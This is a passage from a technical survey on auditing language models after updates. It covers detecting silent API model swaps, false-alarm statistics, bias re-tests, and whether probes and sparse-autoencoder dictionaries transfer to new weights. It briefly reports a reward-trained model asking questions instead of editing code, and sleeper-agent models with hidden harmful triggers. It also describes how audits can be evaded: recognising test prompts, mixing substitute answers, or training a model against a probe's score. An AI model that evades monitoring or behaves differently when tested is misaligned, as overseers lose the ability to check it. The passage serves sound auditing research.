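A provider could also interfere with the test by recognising the prompt "x" and answering it from the old model, or by refusing such short requests. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, though not on its own API. A bigger problem is that only 23 percent of the endpoints Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities.

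### When the service returns only text

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a companion method, B3IT, for the other services. B3IT uses "border inputs", prompts where the model's two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied.

If the raw scores of two leading tokens differ by δ, the model picks the leader e^(δ/T) times as often as the runner-up at temperature T (the randomness setting). Suppose the two tokens are tied, and an update moves their scores apart by 0.01. At T = 1, the ratio becomes e^0.01, so the split goes from 50:50 to 50.25:49.75, and the auditor would need hundreds of thousands of samples to detect it reliably. At T = 0.001, the ratio becomes e^10, or about 22,000, so the model picks the same token almost every time and a few samples are enough to detect the change. But if one token was already well ahead, lowering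 the temperature hides small changes.

To find border inputs, the auditor sends thousands of very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those whose first output token varies. Rounding inside the computer makes exact ties between the most likely tokens common enough to find, though they should otherwise be extremely rare. The auditor then samples five border inputs 50 times each as a reference. Every later check takes three samples per input.

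Raising an alarm whenever one of the two tokens fails to appear would catch almost every collapse onto one token, but it would also raise far too many false alarms. With a single border input, this rule would miss a collapse only if the 50 reference samples had also missed the other token, which has a 1 in 2^50 chance of happening. But even if nothing has changed, three samples are identical with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or one in four. Chauvin and colleagues therefore averaged the differences over all five inputs, and on live services they also required a change to persist for at least four days.

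In laboratory tests, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks, and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. At the same price, the next-best method that uses only text reached 0.61. The researchers found border inputs on up to 78 percent of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and saw eight persistent changes. One of these has an independent explanation in a public changelog from the hosting company Together AI. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* describes the switch as silent because users who didn't read the changelog had no warning.

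This is less promising for audits of frontier models. Chauvin and colleagues left out endpoints that cost more than 50 cents per million tokens on average, which excludes the most expensive models. B3IT also requires access to the first token and control over the temperature. It failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, and some current models, including Claude Fable 5.1, don't accept a temperature setting.

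### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

Both methods compare a service with its own past. An auditor who can run the audited weights, or who saved enough answers from them, can compare the service with the audited model directly. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) do this with ordinary-looking questions, which make the test hard for the provider to recognise. A provider that recognises the test can answer the auditor's questions with the audited model and everyone else's with a cheaper one. Wu and colleagues point out that any fixed set of questions will eventually leak and fail in this way.

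Many of these tests fail to detect quantization (rounding the model's weights), even when the provider does nothing to hide it. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the answers of four models from those of their quantized copies, and accuracy stayed around 50 percent, no better than chance. Benchmarks were hardly better at telling them apart. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2 percent on a standard test of knowledge, and its quantized copy scored 77.8. A provider can also hide a substitute model by mixing its responses with the original's. When the substitute produced only a fifth of the responses, a leading statistical test flagged the service about as often as it flags an honest one.

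Legitimate differences between providers are even harder to deal with. Providers choose their own temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts, mostly without documenting them, and these choices change the model's answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, adjusted two earlier tests, including the one by Zhu and colleagues, to tolerate such differences. With 200 requests, neither adjusted test could detect a provider that answered one request in ten with a different model.

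*API-TAIL* avoids this problem by scoring how surprising each individual answer is under the claimed model. It fits one temperature to the whole batch to account for the provider's settings, then counts the answers that remain extremely surprising. This works because a different setting makes every answer slightly more surprising, while a substitute model produces a few extremely surprising ones. With 200 requests, the method detected 10 percent substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of the 16 settings tested.

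*API-TAIL* never detected Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model, when it replaced 10 percent of the answers, and caught it only 7 percent of the time at 25 percent. In these tests, the substitute was served by its own developer with default settings. *API-TAIL* had more success when another provider served the same model. The failure matters because an auditor needs to catch switches between neighbouring releases, although a normal update replaces all of the answers, not a tenth of them.

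A test that ignores legitimate changes in settings will also tend to miss small changes in the weights. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) accepts this trade-off deliberately. Its test flagged a different base model in 78 percent of trials and a slightly different temperature in only 8 percent, which suits a customer who suspects fraud. Log-probability tracking, by contrast, reacts to both new weights and new graphics chips. The more sensitive test is better for an auditor, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed change to the model.

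### Counting false alarms

Even so, false alarms add up. Suppose an auditor tests a service every week and accepts a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each time. If the tests are independent, an unchanged model gets through all 52 weeks without an alarm with probability 0.99^52, or about 0.59. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is therefore

1 − 0.99^52 ≈ 0.41

or 41 percent. With daily tests it rises to 97 percent, and hourly tests would produce about 88 false alarms a year. This explains why Chauvin and colleagues set such a high bar for their hourly checks.

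The auditor can lower the false-alarm rate of each test to 0.1 percent, which brings the yearly chance of a false alarm down to 5 percent but makes small changes harder to detect. Repeating the test after every alarm is usually better. A lasting change will show up again, while the probability of two false alarms in a row is 0.01 × 0.01, which gives a yearly chance of about half a percent. This works only if the second test is independent of the first, so the auditor should wait long enough for a temporary fault at the provider to pass.

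The same problem arises when an auditor tests many properties on one day. If the auditor tests nine properties at the usual 5 percent threshold and the tests are independent, an unchanged model will appear to have changed on at least one property 37 percent of the time. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each property, and the correction matters in the best-documented re-test of a commercial model.

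### The same identifier a year later

Facchini asked OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 to play a venture capital investor on 14 September 2025 and again on 14 September 2026. The model read a pitch for a language-learning app and decided whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name and university varied, in 216 combinations repeated 25 times each, for 5,400 calls per date. The prompt files for the two dates are byte-for-byte identical, so any difference between the two sets of answers must come from chance or from something on OpenAI's side.

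Facchini measured the effects of nine founder characteristics: attending an elite university, being a woman, five ethnic or national origins, and two university countries. In a joint test, the nine effects differed between the two dates (p = 0.005). The bonus for founders from elite universities fell from about €17,000 to €13,000, and a bonus for French names disappeared.

These individual results are less secure than the joint one because the design contains only 36 founder names, and the results may not hold for others. When Facchini treated each name as one observation and corrected for testing nine effects, no single effect had changed significantly, not even the one for French names (p = 0.13). The pattern as a whole had changed, but it is uncertain which part of it did. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the overall change, since a further run five weeks later showed no detectable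 difference from the second.

In 2025, Facchini did not store the model name returned with each answer, and OpenAI's usage history no longer reaches back that far, so only the program that sent the requests shows which model they went to. The 2025 log-probability tracking doesn't help either, because its data end in December, nine months before the second date. Tracking this one model hourly would have cost 14 cents and could have shown the day of any sudden change.

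Even recording the model name does little to guarantee that the model is unchanged. Facchini tested Claude Fable 5.1 with the same settings in September and October 2026, and the returned model name was the same both times. Yet the model's preference for elite founders rose from 0.71 to 0.88 (Cohen's d, the gap between two groups divided by the typical spread, where 0.2 counts as small). Facchini repeated the test only once for each model and can't rule out that Fable 5.1 varies this much from run to run. If it doesn't, the natural explanation would be a change in how the model is served, since Anthropic promises fixed weights for this identifier.

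### Properties of one model and properties of a class

Facchini also tested the successors to the 2025 models, and the result is more encouraging for auditors. Founders from elite universities got more money in all 16 runs, which covered models from five companies over 13 months. The size of the preference ranged from 0.17 to 0.88. In a further study of six models and six pitches, the preference was statistically significant in 33 of 36 combinations, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

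Facchini explains this by asking where a property resides and who controls changes to the model. A property can belong to one model, like a flaw that arose in a single training run, or to a whole class of models, because companies train them on similar data in similar ways. A class property will probably survive an update, but the measurement describes only one model. If the provider controls that model, an update can make the measurement outdated at any time without the auditor noticing. An auditor who found the elite preference in 2025 could reasonably expect it in 2026, but could not have relied on the old figure.

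The auditor also could not have relied on the bias appearing in the same measure. DeepSeek-V3.1 funded founders from elite universities slightly more often than others, by 7 percentage points, and gave the ones it funded about €30,000 more than other funded founders. In its successor, the gap in funding decisions grew to 33 points and the gap in amounts shrank to about €9,000. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported that the bias had mostly gone.

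The evidence for the theory is limited. Facchini developed it after seeing the data from the first two dates, and presents these results as a consistency check. Three of the four comparisons between a model and its successor also span a year, so they can't separate the effect of the new model from the effects of other changes in that time. And a preference for Harvard graduates is among the most likely candidates for a class property, since most of the text that companies train on presumably reflects it.

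Extending the theory to goals would be risky. Some dispositions may well belong to the class, such as flattery if it comes from training on human approval. But Composer's habit of asking questions instead of editing code came from one company's reward, and there is no reason to expect it elsewhere. An auditor who finds a goal in a single model usually can't tell which kind it is. Facchini's audit was also purely behavioural. Two models can share a preference but represent it along different directions, so an old probe could stop working even if the class property lasted.

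### What an alarm means

Outside tests can detect that something has changed, but not what. New weights, a new system prompt, rounding or a different chip can all trigger the same alarm, and Wu and colleagues say the cause can't be identified from text alone. The size of the shift is also a poor guide to its importance. Across seven services, they found little connection between how far a service's answers deviated from the reference and how well it did on a difficult science test, though seven is a small sample.

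An alarm is even weaker evidence that the model's goals have changed, because a training step on one harmless conversation can set off the most sensitive test, just as a step towards a dangerous goal can. The absence of an alarm is somewhat more informative, at least where log-probability tracking works, because ordinary fine-tuning changes all the weights and should affect even the answer to the prompt "x", though a small LoRA update might not.

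An alarm therefore gives the auditor a reason to ask the developer what happened and to request the hash of the weights now in use. If the hash has changed, the auditor needs access to the new model's activations to check whether the old findings about the model's goals still hold.

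## Testing whether the old concept readings work on the new weights

If the hash shows that the weights have changed, and the developer grants access to the new ones, the easiest next step is a transfer test. The auditor applies a probe or dictionary from the old checkpoint, unchanged, to the new checkpoint and measures how much accuracy it loses. For simple concepts, old tools have mostly worked better than the three-number example with the swapped activations would lead us to expect, but they give much weaker support to claims about goals.

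### How a transfer test works

With a probe, the test has four steps:

1. Freeze the old probe, including its coefficients, its offset, the layer it reads and any rescaling of the activations.
2. Run the same labelled prompts through both checkpoints and record the activations at that layer. The probe must not have seen these prompts in training.
3. Score both sets of activations with the frozen probe and compare the AUCs, which here measure how often a harmful prompt scores above a harmless one.
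4. Fit a new probe to the new checkpoint with the original training prompts, and score it on the same test prompts.

The new probe's performance is a rough upper limit on how well the old one could do. If the old probe fails and the new one works, the concept's representation has moved, and refitting solves the problem. If both fail, the new model may no longer represent the concept in a form that a linear probe can read at that layer. If the old probe does as well as before but the new one does much better, the old probe is still usable but misses information that the update made available.

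### Probes on distilled and instruction-tuned models

Tsatsos ran this test for harmful requests on four open base models, which have only been through pretraining. Each has two successors. One is the developer's own instruction-tuned chat model, and the other is a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with its larger model R1. The probe's training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 450 questions in which harmless and harmful questions use the same alarming words, such as "kill" in questions about killing a Python process and killing a person. Tsatsos always tested the probe on types of question that were missing from its training.

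| Base model | Successor | Rotation | Old probe on base model | Old probe on successor | New probe on successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
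| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The last three columns are AUCs. Moving to a successor changed the old probe's AUC by between −0.011 and +0.027. On an independent set of nearly 2,000 prompts from the OR-Bench benchmark, the change was between −0.015 and +0.053. The probes may still lose some AUC, since the confidence interval for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes a loss of 0.045. Tsatsos also warns that the intervals are too narrow because the eight rounds of testing shared most of their training prompts. The agreement across four model families is better evidence than any single row.

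Comparing an old probe only with its earlier result can hide the fact that a new probe would do better. On OR-Bench, the old probe's AUC rose from 0.702 on the Qwen2.5-14B base model to 0.755 on the chat model, but a new probe reached 0.815. The new probe's score is only a rough ceiling, since on the chat version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B the old probe scored 0.763 and the new one 0.735.

The old threshold can also stop working while the AUC stays stable. The AUC depends only on the ranking of the prompts, so adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged. On the base models, as mentioned earlier, the probes falsely flagged 29 to 42 percent of prompts that only sounded harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes with the same threshold flagged 38 to 68 percent. An audit that reported how often a model "detects harm" would have been wrong after the update, even though its probe had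 passed the transfer test.

To set a new threshold, auditors need labelled prompts that resemble the model's real traffic. When Tsatsos chose a threshold that caught 90 percent of the harmful XSTest prompts, it caught only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

Some of the good transfer may also come from probes that mostly detect alarming words. Such probes should transfer easily, because the old and new models receive the same words. On OR-Bench, a classifier that saw only the text of the prompts reached 0.640, and the probe on the Llama base model reached just 0.669. The evidence that the probes detect more than alarming words is stronger on XSTest, where the words alone are less predictive and the probes beat the text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20.

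### What the rotation predicts

The rotation column shows how far the concept moved. For each model, Tsatsos subtracted the average activation on safe prompts from the average activation on unsafe prompts to get a "safety direction", then measured the angle between the old and new directions. The two directions have to be rescaled to the same units because otherwise a few very large activations dominate the result. Without rescaling, the cosine of the angle for one model ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were sampled.

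A rotation of 30 degrees sounds like serious damage, and a simple model shows how much to expect. Let d be the gap between the average harmful and the average harmless score, divided by the spread of the scores within each group. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Now suppose that the harmful and the harmless prompts form two equally round clouds in activation space, and that the line between their centres turns by an angle θ away from the probe's direction. A round cloud is equally wide from every side, so the spread of the scores stays the same. The distance between the centres, measured along the old direction, shrinks to cos θ times its full length. The old probe therefore keeps a share cos θ of the separation that a new probe would find.

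For the distilled Llama model, the new probe's AUC of 0.930 corresponds to a separation of d = 2.09. The old probe is at an angle of 35.1 degrees to the new one, and the cosine of that angle is 0.82, so the old probe should have a separation of 1.71 and an AUC of 0.886. It scored 0.897. An 18 percent smaller separation should lower the AUC by only 0.044 here, because AUC changes slowly with separation when it is already high.

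Across the four distilled models, the old probes kept 88 to 98 percent of the separation, more than the 82 to 86 percent predicted from the angles. This is probably because a probe's scores don't change when activations move at right angles to its direction. Suppose that harmful prompts in the old model averaged 2 units higher than harmless ones on activation A and no higher on activation B, and that the probe read only A. After an update, they are still 2 units higher on A but are now also 1.15 units higher on B. The safety direction has turned by 30 degrees, but the gap in the old probe's scores has not changed.

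How much the old probe misses then depends on how useful B is. If the prompts in each group cluster as tightly on B as on A, a new probe can use both, and the old one keeps 87 percent of the available separation, as the formula predicts. The old probe keeps nearly all of the separation if the prompts vary widely on B for unrelated reasons, because a new probe then gains little from B.

Tsatsos treats this pattern as exploratory. It rests on four models, and among the instruction-tuned successors, the old probe kept more of its performance than predicted in two cases and less in the other two. The size of the rotation was not clearly related to the change in AUC. The rotation was also not specific to safety, since distillation rotated most directions built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", by similar amounts.

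Other measures of internal change are no better as a substitute for running the probe to see whether it still works. In *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, Tonmoy (2026) fine-tuned a small text-search model in two ways that moved its representations equally far by two standard measures. One version searched about as well as before, while the other lost 10 points on a standard search benchmark.

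### Several updates in a row

Each of these results covers a single step from a base model to a successor. An auditor of a commercial product is more likely to face a series of updates. As an illustration, suppose that every update turns the concept's direction by the same angle θ, each time towards a fresh direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. The cosines then multiply, so that after n updates the cosine between the original and the current direction is

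cosⁿ θ

After five updates of 17 degrees each, the cosine is 0.956⁵, or about 0.80, which is a total angle of 37 degrees. With updates of 35 degrees, it is 0.819⁵, or about 0.37, a total of 68 degrees. If a new probe could still reach an AUC of 0.93, the round-cloud formula would put the old probe's AUC at about 0.88 after the 17-degree updates and 0.71 after the 35-degree ones.

Real updates may not follow this pattern. If all five turned the direction the same way, even the 17-degree steps would add up to 85 degrees and leave the old probe almost useless. If later updates partly reversed earlier ones, the total would be smaller. Most product updates probably change a model less than turning a base model into a chat or reasoning model does. But the arithmetic still supports comparing each new checkpoint with the one the auditor originally examined, because five comparisons between neighbouring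 checkpoints could each show a cosine of 0.956 and look harmless even when the total change is large.

Reinforcement learning might change a model's representations much less than fine-tuning on examples does, though the evidence conflicts. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos included checkpoints that other researchers had trained from the same base models by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations on a given prompt had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base model, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models, and the old probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left these checkpoints out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes, and cautions against using them to draw conclusions about reinforcement learning in general.

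*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a training run with more change. The researchers kept a sparse autoencoder fixed while the model trained, and the set of active features drifted steadily away from the original. Of the features active at either the start or the end of training, 71.6 percent were active at both. If the two sets are equally large, about one in six of the original features dropped out and as many new ones appeared. The largest changes were in the layers nearest the output. The reconstruction error rose only from 52.1 to 53.9 percent of the variance, so an auditor who tracked only that number would have seen almost no sign of the drift. The autoencoder also missed about half of the variance from the start, so it can't show what happened in that half.

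### Old dictionaries on new weights

The transfer test for a sparse autoencoder works in the same way, except that the auditor usually measures how well the old dictionary rebuilds the new activations. The question goes back to Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*. They took the chat version of Mistral-7B, replaced the activations at a middle layer with the reconstruction from a dictionary trained on the base model, and checked how well the chat model still predicted text. The usual measure is

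share recovered = (L₀ − L) / (L₀ − L₁)

where L is the prediction loss with the reconstruction in place, L₁ the loss of the untouched model, and L₀ the loss with the activations set to zero. Here L₁ was 1.70 and L₀ was 10.37. Tsatsos cites a recovery of 98.85 percent for the base dictionary and 99.01 percent for one trained on the chat model itself, which correspond to losses of about 1.80 and 1.79. The percentages flatter both dictionaries, because setting all activations to zero wrecks the model so thoroughly that almost anything looks good by comparison. The tiny gap between the two dictionaries is more informative.

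The old dictionary could not rebuild some unusually large activations, which made up less than 1 percent of the total and many of which came at the very start of a text. It also did not transfer at all on Gemma v1 2B, a small Google model whose chat training had changed the weights far more than usual.

A dictionary can rebuild the activations well and still give very different readings. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them to the chat versions. The unexplained variance rose by 7 to 8 percent. About 5 percent came from running the base model on chat conversations instead of ordinary text, and the new weights added only 2 to 3 percent. An auditor who tests an old dictionary on a new kind of text can therefore easily blame the update for a loss that the text caused.

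Galichin and colleagues then looked at the tokens on which the base and chat models' activations differed most, which made up 13 to 17 percent of all tokens. The dictionary still reconstructed the chat model's activations on these tokens, but with different features. Of all the features active in either model on such a token, only 10 to 50 percent were active in both. They call this feature drift: the old features remain relevant but fire at different times.

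The researchers' example is refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They picked the 64 features that responded most specifically to harmful instructions in the chat model, did the same for the base model, and found only five features on both lists. The chat model's features also had a larger causal effect on refusal. When the researchers combined them into one direction and removed it from the activations, the share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 100 to about 10 percent. Removing the direction built from the base model's features lowered it only to about 70 percent.

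The set-up may explain part of this contrast, because the researchers read the chat model at the end of its conversation template and the base model, which has no template, at a line break. Still, if an auditor had listed the features behind the base model's response to harmful requests, that list would have been mostly wrong for the chat model, and good reconstruction would not have revealed the error. The feature labels might still have applied after the update, but the findings about when those features fire would not have.

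Narrow updates may do less damage to the old readings. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on mathematical reasoning mainly shifted a small subset of features tied to particular abilities. If that holds for other narrow updates, an auditor could use the old dictionary to find the features that moved and re-examine those first.

Compression also seems fairly harmless. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, deleted half of the weights in the main components of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. Dictionaries from the full models worked on the compressed models nearly as well as dictionaries trained on the compressed models themselves. This is encouraging for auditors who find that a provider serves a compressed version of the audited model under a different hash. However,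 the experiments tested deleting weights, not rounding them, which providers also do to save memory.

Old dictionaries work less well after repeated retraining. Gupte and colleagues retrained Gemma-2-2B five times on its own output. Compared with retraining on human text, this raised the old dictionary's reconstruction loss negligibly at an early layer, moderately at a middle layer, and by a large and growing amount at a late layer. This is a concern for auditors studying a model's goals, because later layers tend to hold more abstract concepts.

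Gupte and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why adjusting the old dictionary can restore the reconstruction without restoring the features. Suppose two features are at right angles, and a concept has strength 3 on one and 0 on the other. If both features are rotated by 45 degrees within their plane, the same activation has strength 2.12 on each. The reconstruction is still perfect, and a probe that reads both features loses nothing, because the features span the same plane as before. But an auditor who reads one feature at a time now finds the concept split between two. This could explain the spreading that Gupte and colleagues saw in their smaller model, though Gemma-2-2B showed no consistent effect.

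### How much two dictionaries differ on the same weights

When an old dictionary no longer fits, the auditor may train a new one on the new checkpoint and compare the two lists of features. This comparison can mislead, because two dictionaries can differ widely even when the model hasn't changed.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same model and the same data, changing only the random numbers from which training starts (the seed). Since the features come in no particular order, they paired each feature in one dictionary with a unique partner in the other so as to maximize the average cosine between partners. Each feature has one direction for detecting the concept and one for rebuilding the activation. They did the matching separately for each direction, and counted a feature as shared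 if it had the same partner both times and both cosines were at least 0.7.

By this standard, two dictionaries for Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of their features, and two much larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent. Adding more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched features slowly. With nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of the features still appeared in only one. Some unmatched features were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well.

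Longer training raised the overlap, and bigger dictionaries lowered it. An older type of sparse autoencoder, which penalises the total strength of the features instead of fixing how many can be active, was more stable.

Suppose an auditor trains a dictionary on the new checkpoint and finds that it shares 24 percent of its features with the old dictionary. Dictionaries trained on the same checkpoint with different seeds also differ, so this result doesn't show that the update changed three quarters of the model's concepts. To measure the effect of the seed, the auditor has to train a second dictionary on the old checkpoint with another seed. If that dictionary shares 30 percent of its features with the original, only the 6-point difference could reflect a change in the model, and the auditor would need several more seeds to tell whether that difference is more than chance.

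Using a frozen dictionary avoids the problem because there is only one dictionary, so there is good reason to run the transfer test before refitting anything. Starting the new dictionary from the old one should also help, but some of the agreement between them may then come from the shared starting point. Paulo and Belrose suspect that a shared starting point contributed to another group's success in matching dictionaries across the layers of Gemma 2, because all the published dictionaries had started from the same seed.

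In the study by Tsatsos, the coefficients of the old probe and a probe fitted to the distilled model had a cosine similarity of 0.67 to 0.77, lower than the 0.82 to 0.86 for the safety directions. The difference may come from noise in fitting the probes rather than a change in the model, because nobody had measured how much two probes trained on the same model would differ.

One way to make comparisons between dictionaries more reliable is to rely on the features that reappear when a dictionary is trained again with a different random seed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that these stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. But groups of unstable features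 often cover the same small region of activation space from one seed to the next, with each dictionary dividing that region differently. An auditor could therefore compare whole regions and attach individual labels only to the stable features.

The other way is to compare what features do. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a feature from an image model, separately removed its partner from another seed's dictionary, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the original change. Depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary, 12, 41 or 70 percent of the pairs passed, while no pair passed when the partners were shuffled. In the hardest setting, 208 of 512 pairs that pointed in similar directions still failed. Li tested only image models,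 so the percentages may be different for language models, but the result is a reason not to treat a high cosine as proof that two features are the same.

### Different training, different mechanisms for refusal

Some audit claims go beyond where a concept lies and describe how the model uses it. These seem to be more fragile. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, to refuse harmful requests in three different ways:

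- plain fine-tuning on good responses
- fine-tuning on responses that first reason about whether the request is safe
- preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of a better and a worse response

In all three models, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The directions from plain fine-tuning and preference optimisation were closer to each other than to the one from fine-tuning with reasoning. Preference optimisation used about 11,000 prompts instead of 20,000, so its results may partly reflect the difference in data. This doesn't affect the comparison between fine-tuning with and without reasoning.

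Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of the network responsible using activation patching, which copies one component's activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures how the output changes. In Llama, after plain fine-tuning, the component with the strongest effect was a single attention head that made refusal less likely. After training with reasoning, it was a feed-forward block in the last layers, and after preference optimisation, the effect was spread over many such blocks.

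The models' behaviour doesn't reliably reveal these differences. On one set of harmful requests, the Qwen model trained with reasoning complied 4.3 percent of the time and the one trained on preferences 3.8 percent, yet their refusal directions remained distinct throughout the network. An auditor who had explained refusal in one model by naming the components involved could not have applied that explanation to the other.

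A developer who adds reasoning examples to the next round of post-training could accidentally cause such a change. A probe for harmful requests might still pass the transfer test, because the concept of harm seems to come largely from pretraining. In nearly all of these models, even the first layer had some causal effect on refusal. To renew a claim about a mechanism, the auditor has to repeat the interventions on the new weights.

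### From a working probe to a valid audit

Probes that still work on the new weights don't show that an audit of the model's goals still holds. The labels in the study by Tsatsos record whether a well-calibrated model should refuse a given request. This is a property of the request, which a competent model can be expected to represent whatever its goals. A model that had learned to help attackers would benefit from recognising harmful requests just as much as one that had learned to refuse them, so the probe could score equally well on both.

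The closest evidence on goals is work at Anthropic, cited by Tsatsos, on "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to behave normally until a trigger appears and then to cause harm. A simple direction in the activations detected the trigger, and the same direction worked across agents with different hidden goals as long as they shared a base model. This can help catch a model that is about to misbehave, but because the direction works equally well whichever goal the model has, it can't show that an update has replaced one goal with another.

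In the earlier example of a model suspected of seeking its users' approval, passing a transfer test supports the claim that a certain direction still represents approval. The auditor still has to rerun the same situations and reset the threshold to find out whether the concept is active in them, and intervene again to find out whether it causes the praise. The claim that the pattern amounts to a goal was the weakest to begin with, and no transfer result tests it directly. None of the studies above runs a direct test, which would mean taking models with planted goals, like those in AuditBench, updating them in realistic ways, and checking whether the old reading still identifies the goal and detects when it has changed.

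The update may also have added a concept that no old probe covers, and researchers disagree about how often this happens. Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly recombines concepts the base model already has. If so, an old dictionary would at least contain the concepts that make up a new goal. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues mention earlier work that compared two checkpoints directly, a method called model diffing, and found concepts in chat models with no direction in the base model.

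The refusal experiment in Gemma-2-2B is inconclusive. The 64 old features together reached a cosine of only 0.51 with the true refusal direction, so they account for about a quarter of its squared length. The rest may lie in other old features or in something missing from the dictionary.

All of this also assumes that nobody has trained the model against the reading. If a developer uses a probe's score as a training signal, the model may learn to change the score without changing what the score used to indicate.

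## Reading only what an update changed

A transfer test shows whether old probes and dictionaries still work on new weights, but it can't identify concepts that the update added and the old tools don't cover. Model diffing looks for such additions by comparing the internals of two checkpoints and describing only what differs. If an auditor has already examined the older checkpoint thoroughly, a reliable description of the changes might be enough to renew the audit.

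Studying only what an update changed may take less work than repeating the whole audit. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining, so Minder and colleagues expect it to change a limited part of the model, which should be easier to study than the whole. Tsatsos cites a finding that reinforcement learning updates only about 5 to 30 percent of a model's parameters, though a small change can still matter.

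The auditor needs access to both checkpoints, because most of these methods run the same text through each of them. Saved activations can replace the old checkpoint only for the inputs the auditor recorded. The first audit also has to be sound, because the comparison shows only what differs between the two checkpoints. If the old model was already seeking its users' approval and the auditor missed it, the comparison will show no difference, and the auditor will repeat the mistake in the new report.

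### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models at once. For each input, a feature has a single strength f but two directions: d for rebuilding the old model's activation and e for rebuilding the new model's. With offsets b and c, the reconstructions are

x̂_old = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

x̂_new = f₁e₁ + f₂e₂ + … + c

If only the new model uses a concept, the crosscoder doesn't need the old direction for that feature, and its length should shrink towards zero. The usual measure compares the two lengths, |d| and |e|:

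r = ½ × (1 + (|e| − |d|) / max(|e|, |d|))

A feature with |d| = 0.1 and |e| = 2 has r = ½ × (1 + 1.9/2) = 0.975. Minder and colleagues count a feature as new if r is at least 0.9. When the two lengths are equal, r is 0.5, which means both models share the feature.

The original crosscoder, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in 2024, often makes old concepts look new. To keep the number of active features small, its training adds a penalty of f × (|d| + |e|) for each feature. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this penalty can cause the error. In one, the old model has the concept, but represents it more weakly than the new model does. Keeping a short direction for the old model would improve the reconstruction slightly, but if the penalty outweighs the improvement, training shrinks that direction to zero and the feature looks new.

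In the other, both models have the concept equally, say with |d| = |e| = 1. A single shared feature adds f × (1 + 1) = 2f to the penalty. The crosscoder could also store the concept twice, in one feature for the old model only and another for the new model only. Together these add f × (1 + 0) + f × (0 + 1) = 2f. Because the penalty is the same, the crosscoder may learn the two separate features, and an auditor may then conclude that the model lost one concept and gained another. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with identical directions.

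To catch these errors, they calculated what multiple of each supposedly new feature best explained the old model's activations, then divided it by the corresponding multiple for the new model. A ratio near zero means the feature really is new, and a ratio near one means both models have it to the same degree. They also replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of text. Under this rule, storing a concept twice uses two of the limited places instead of one.

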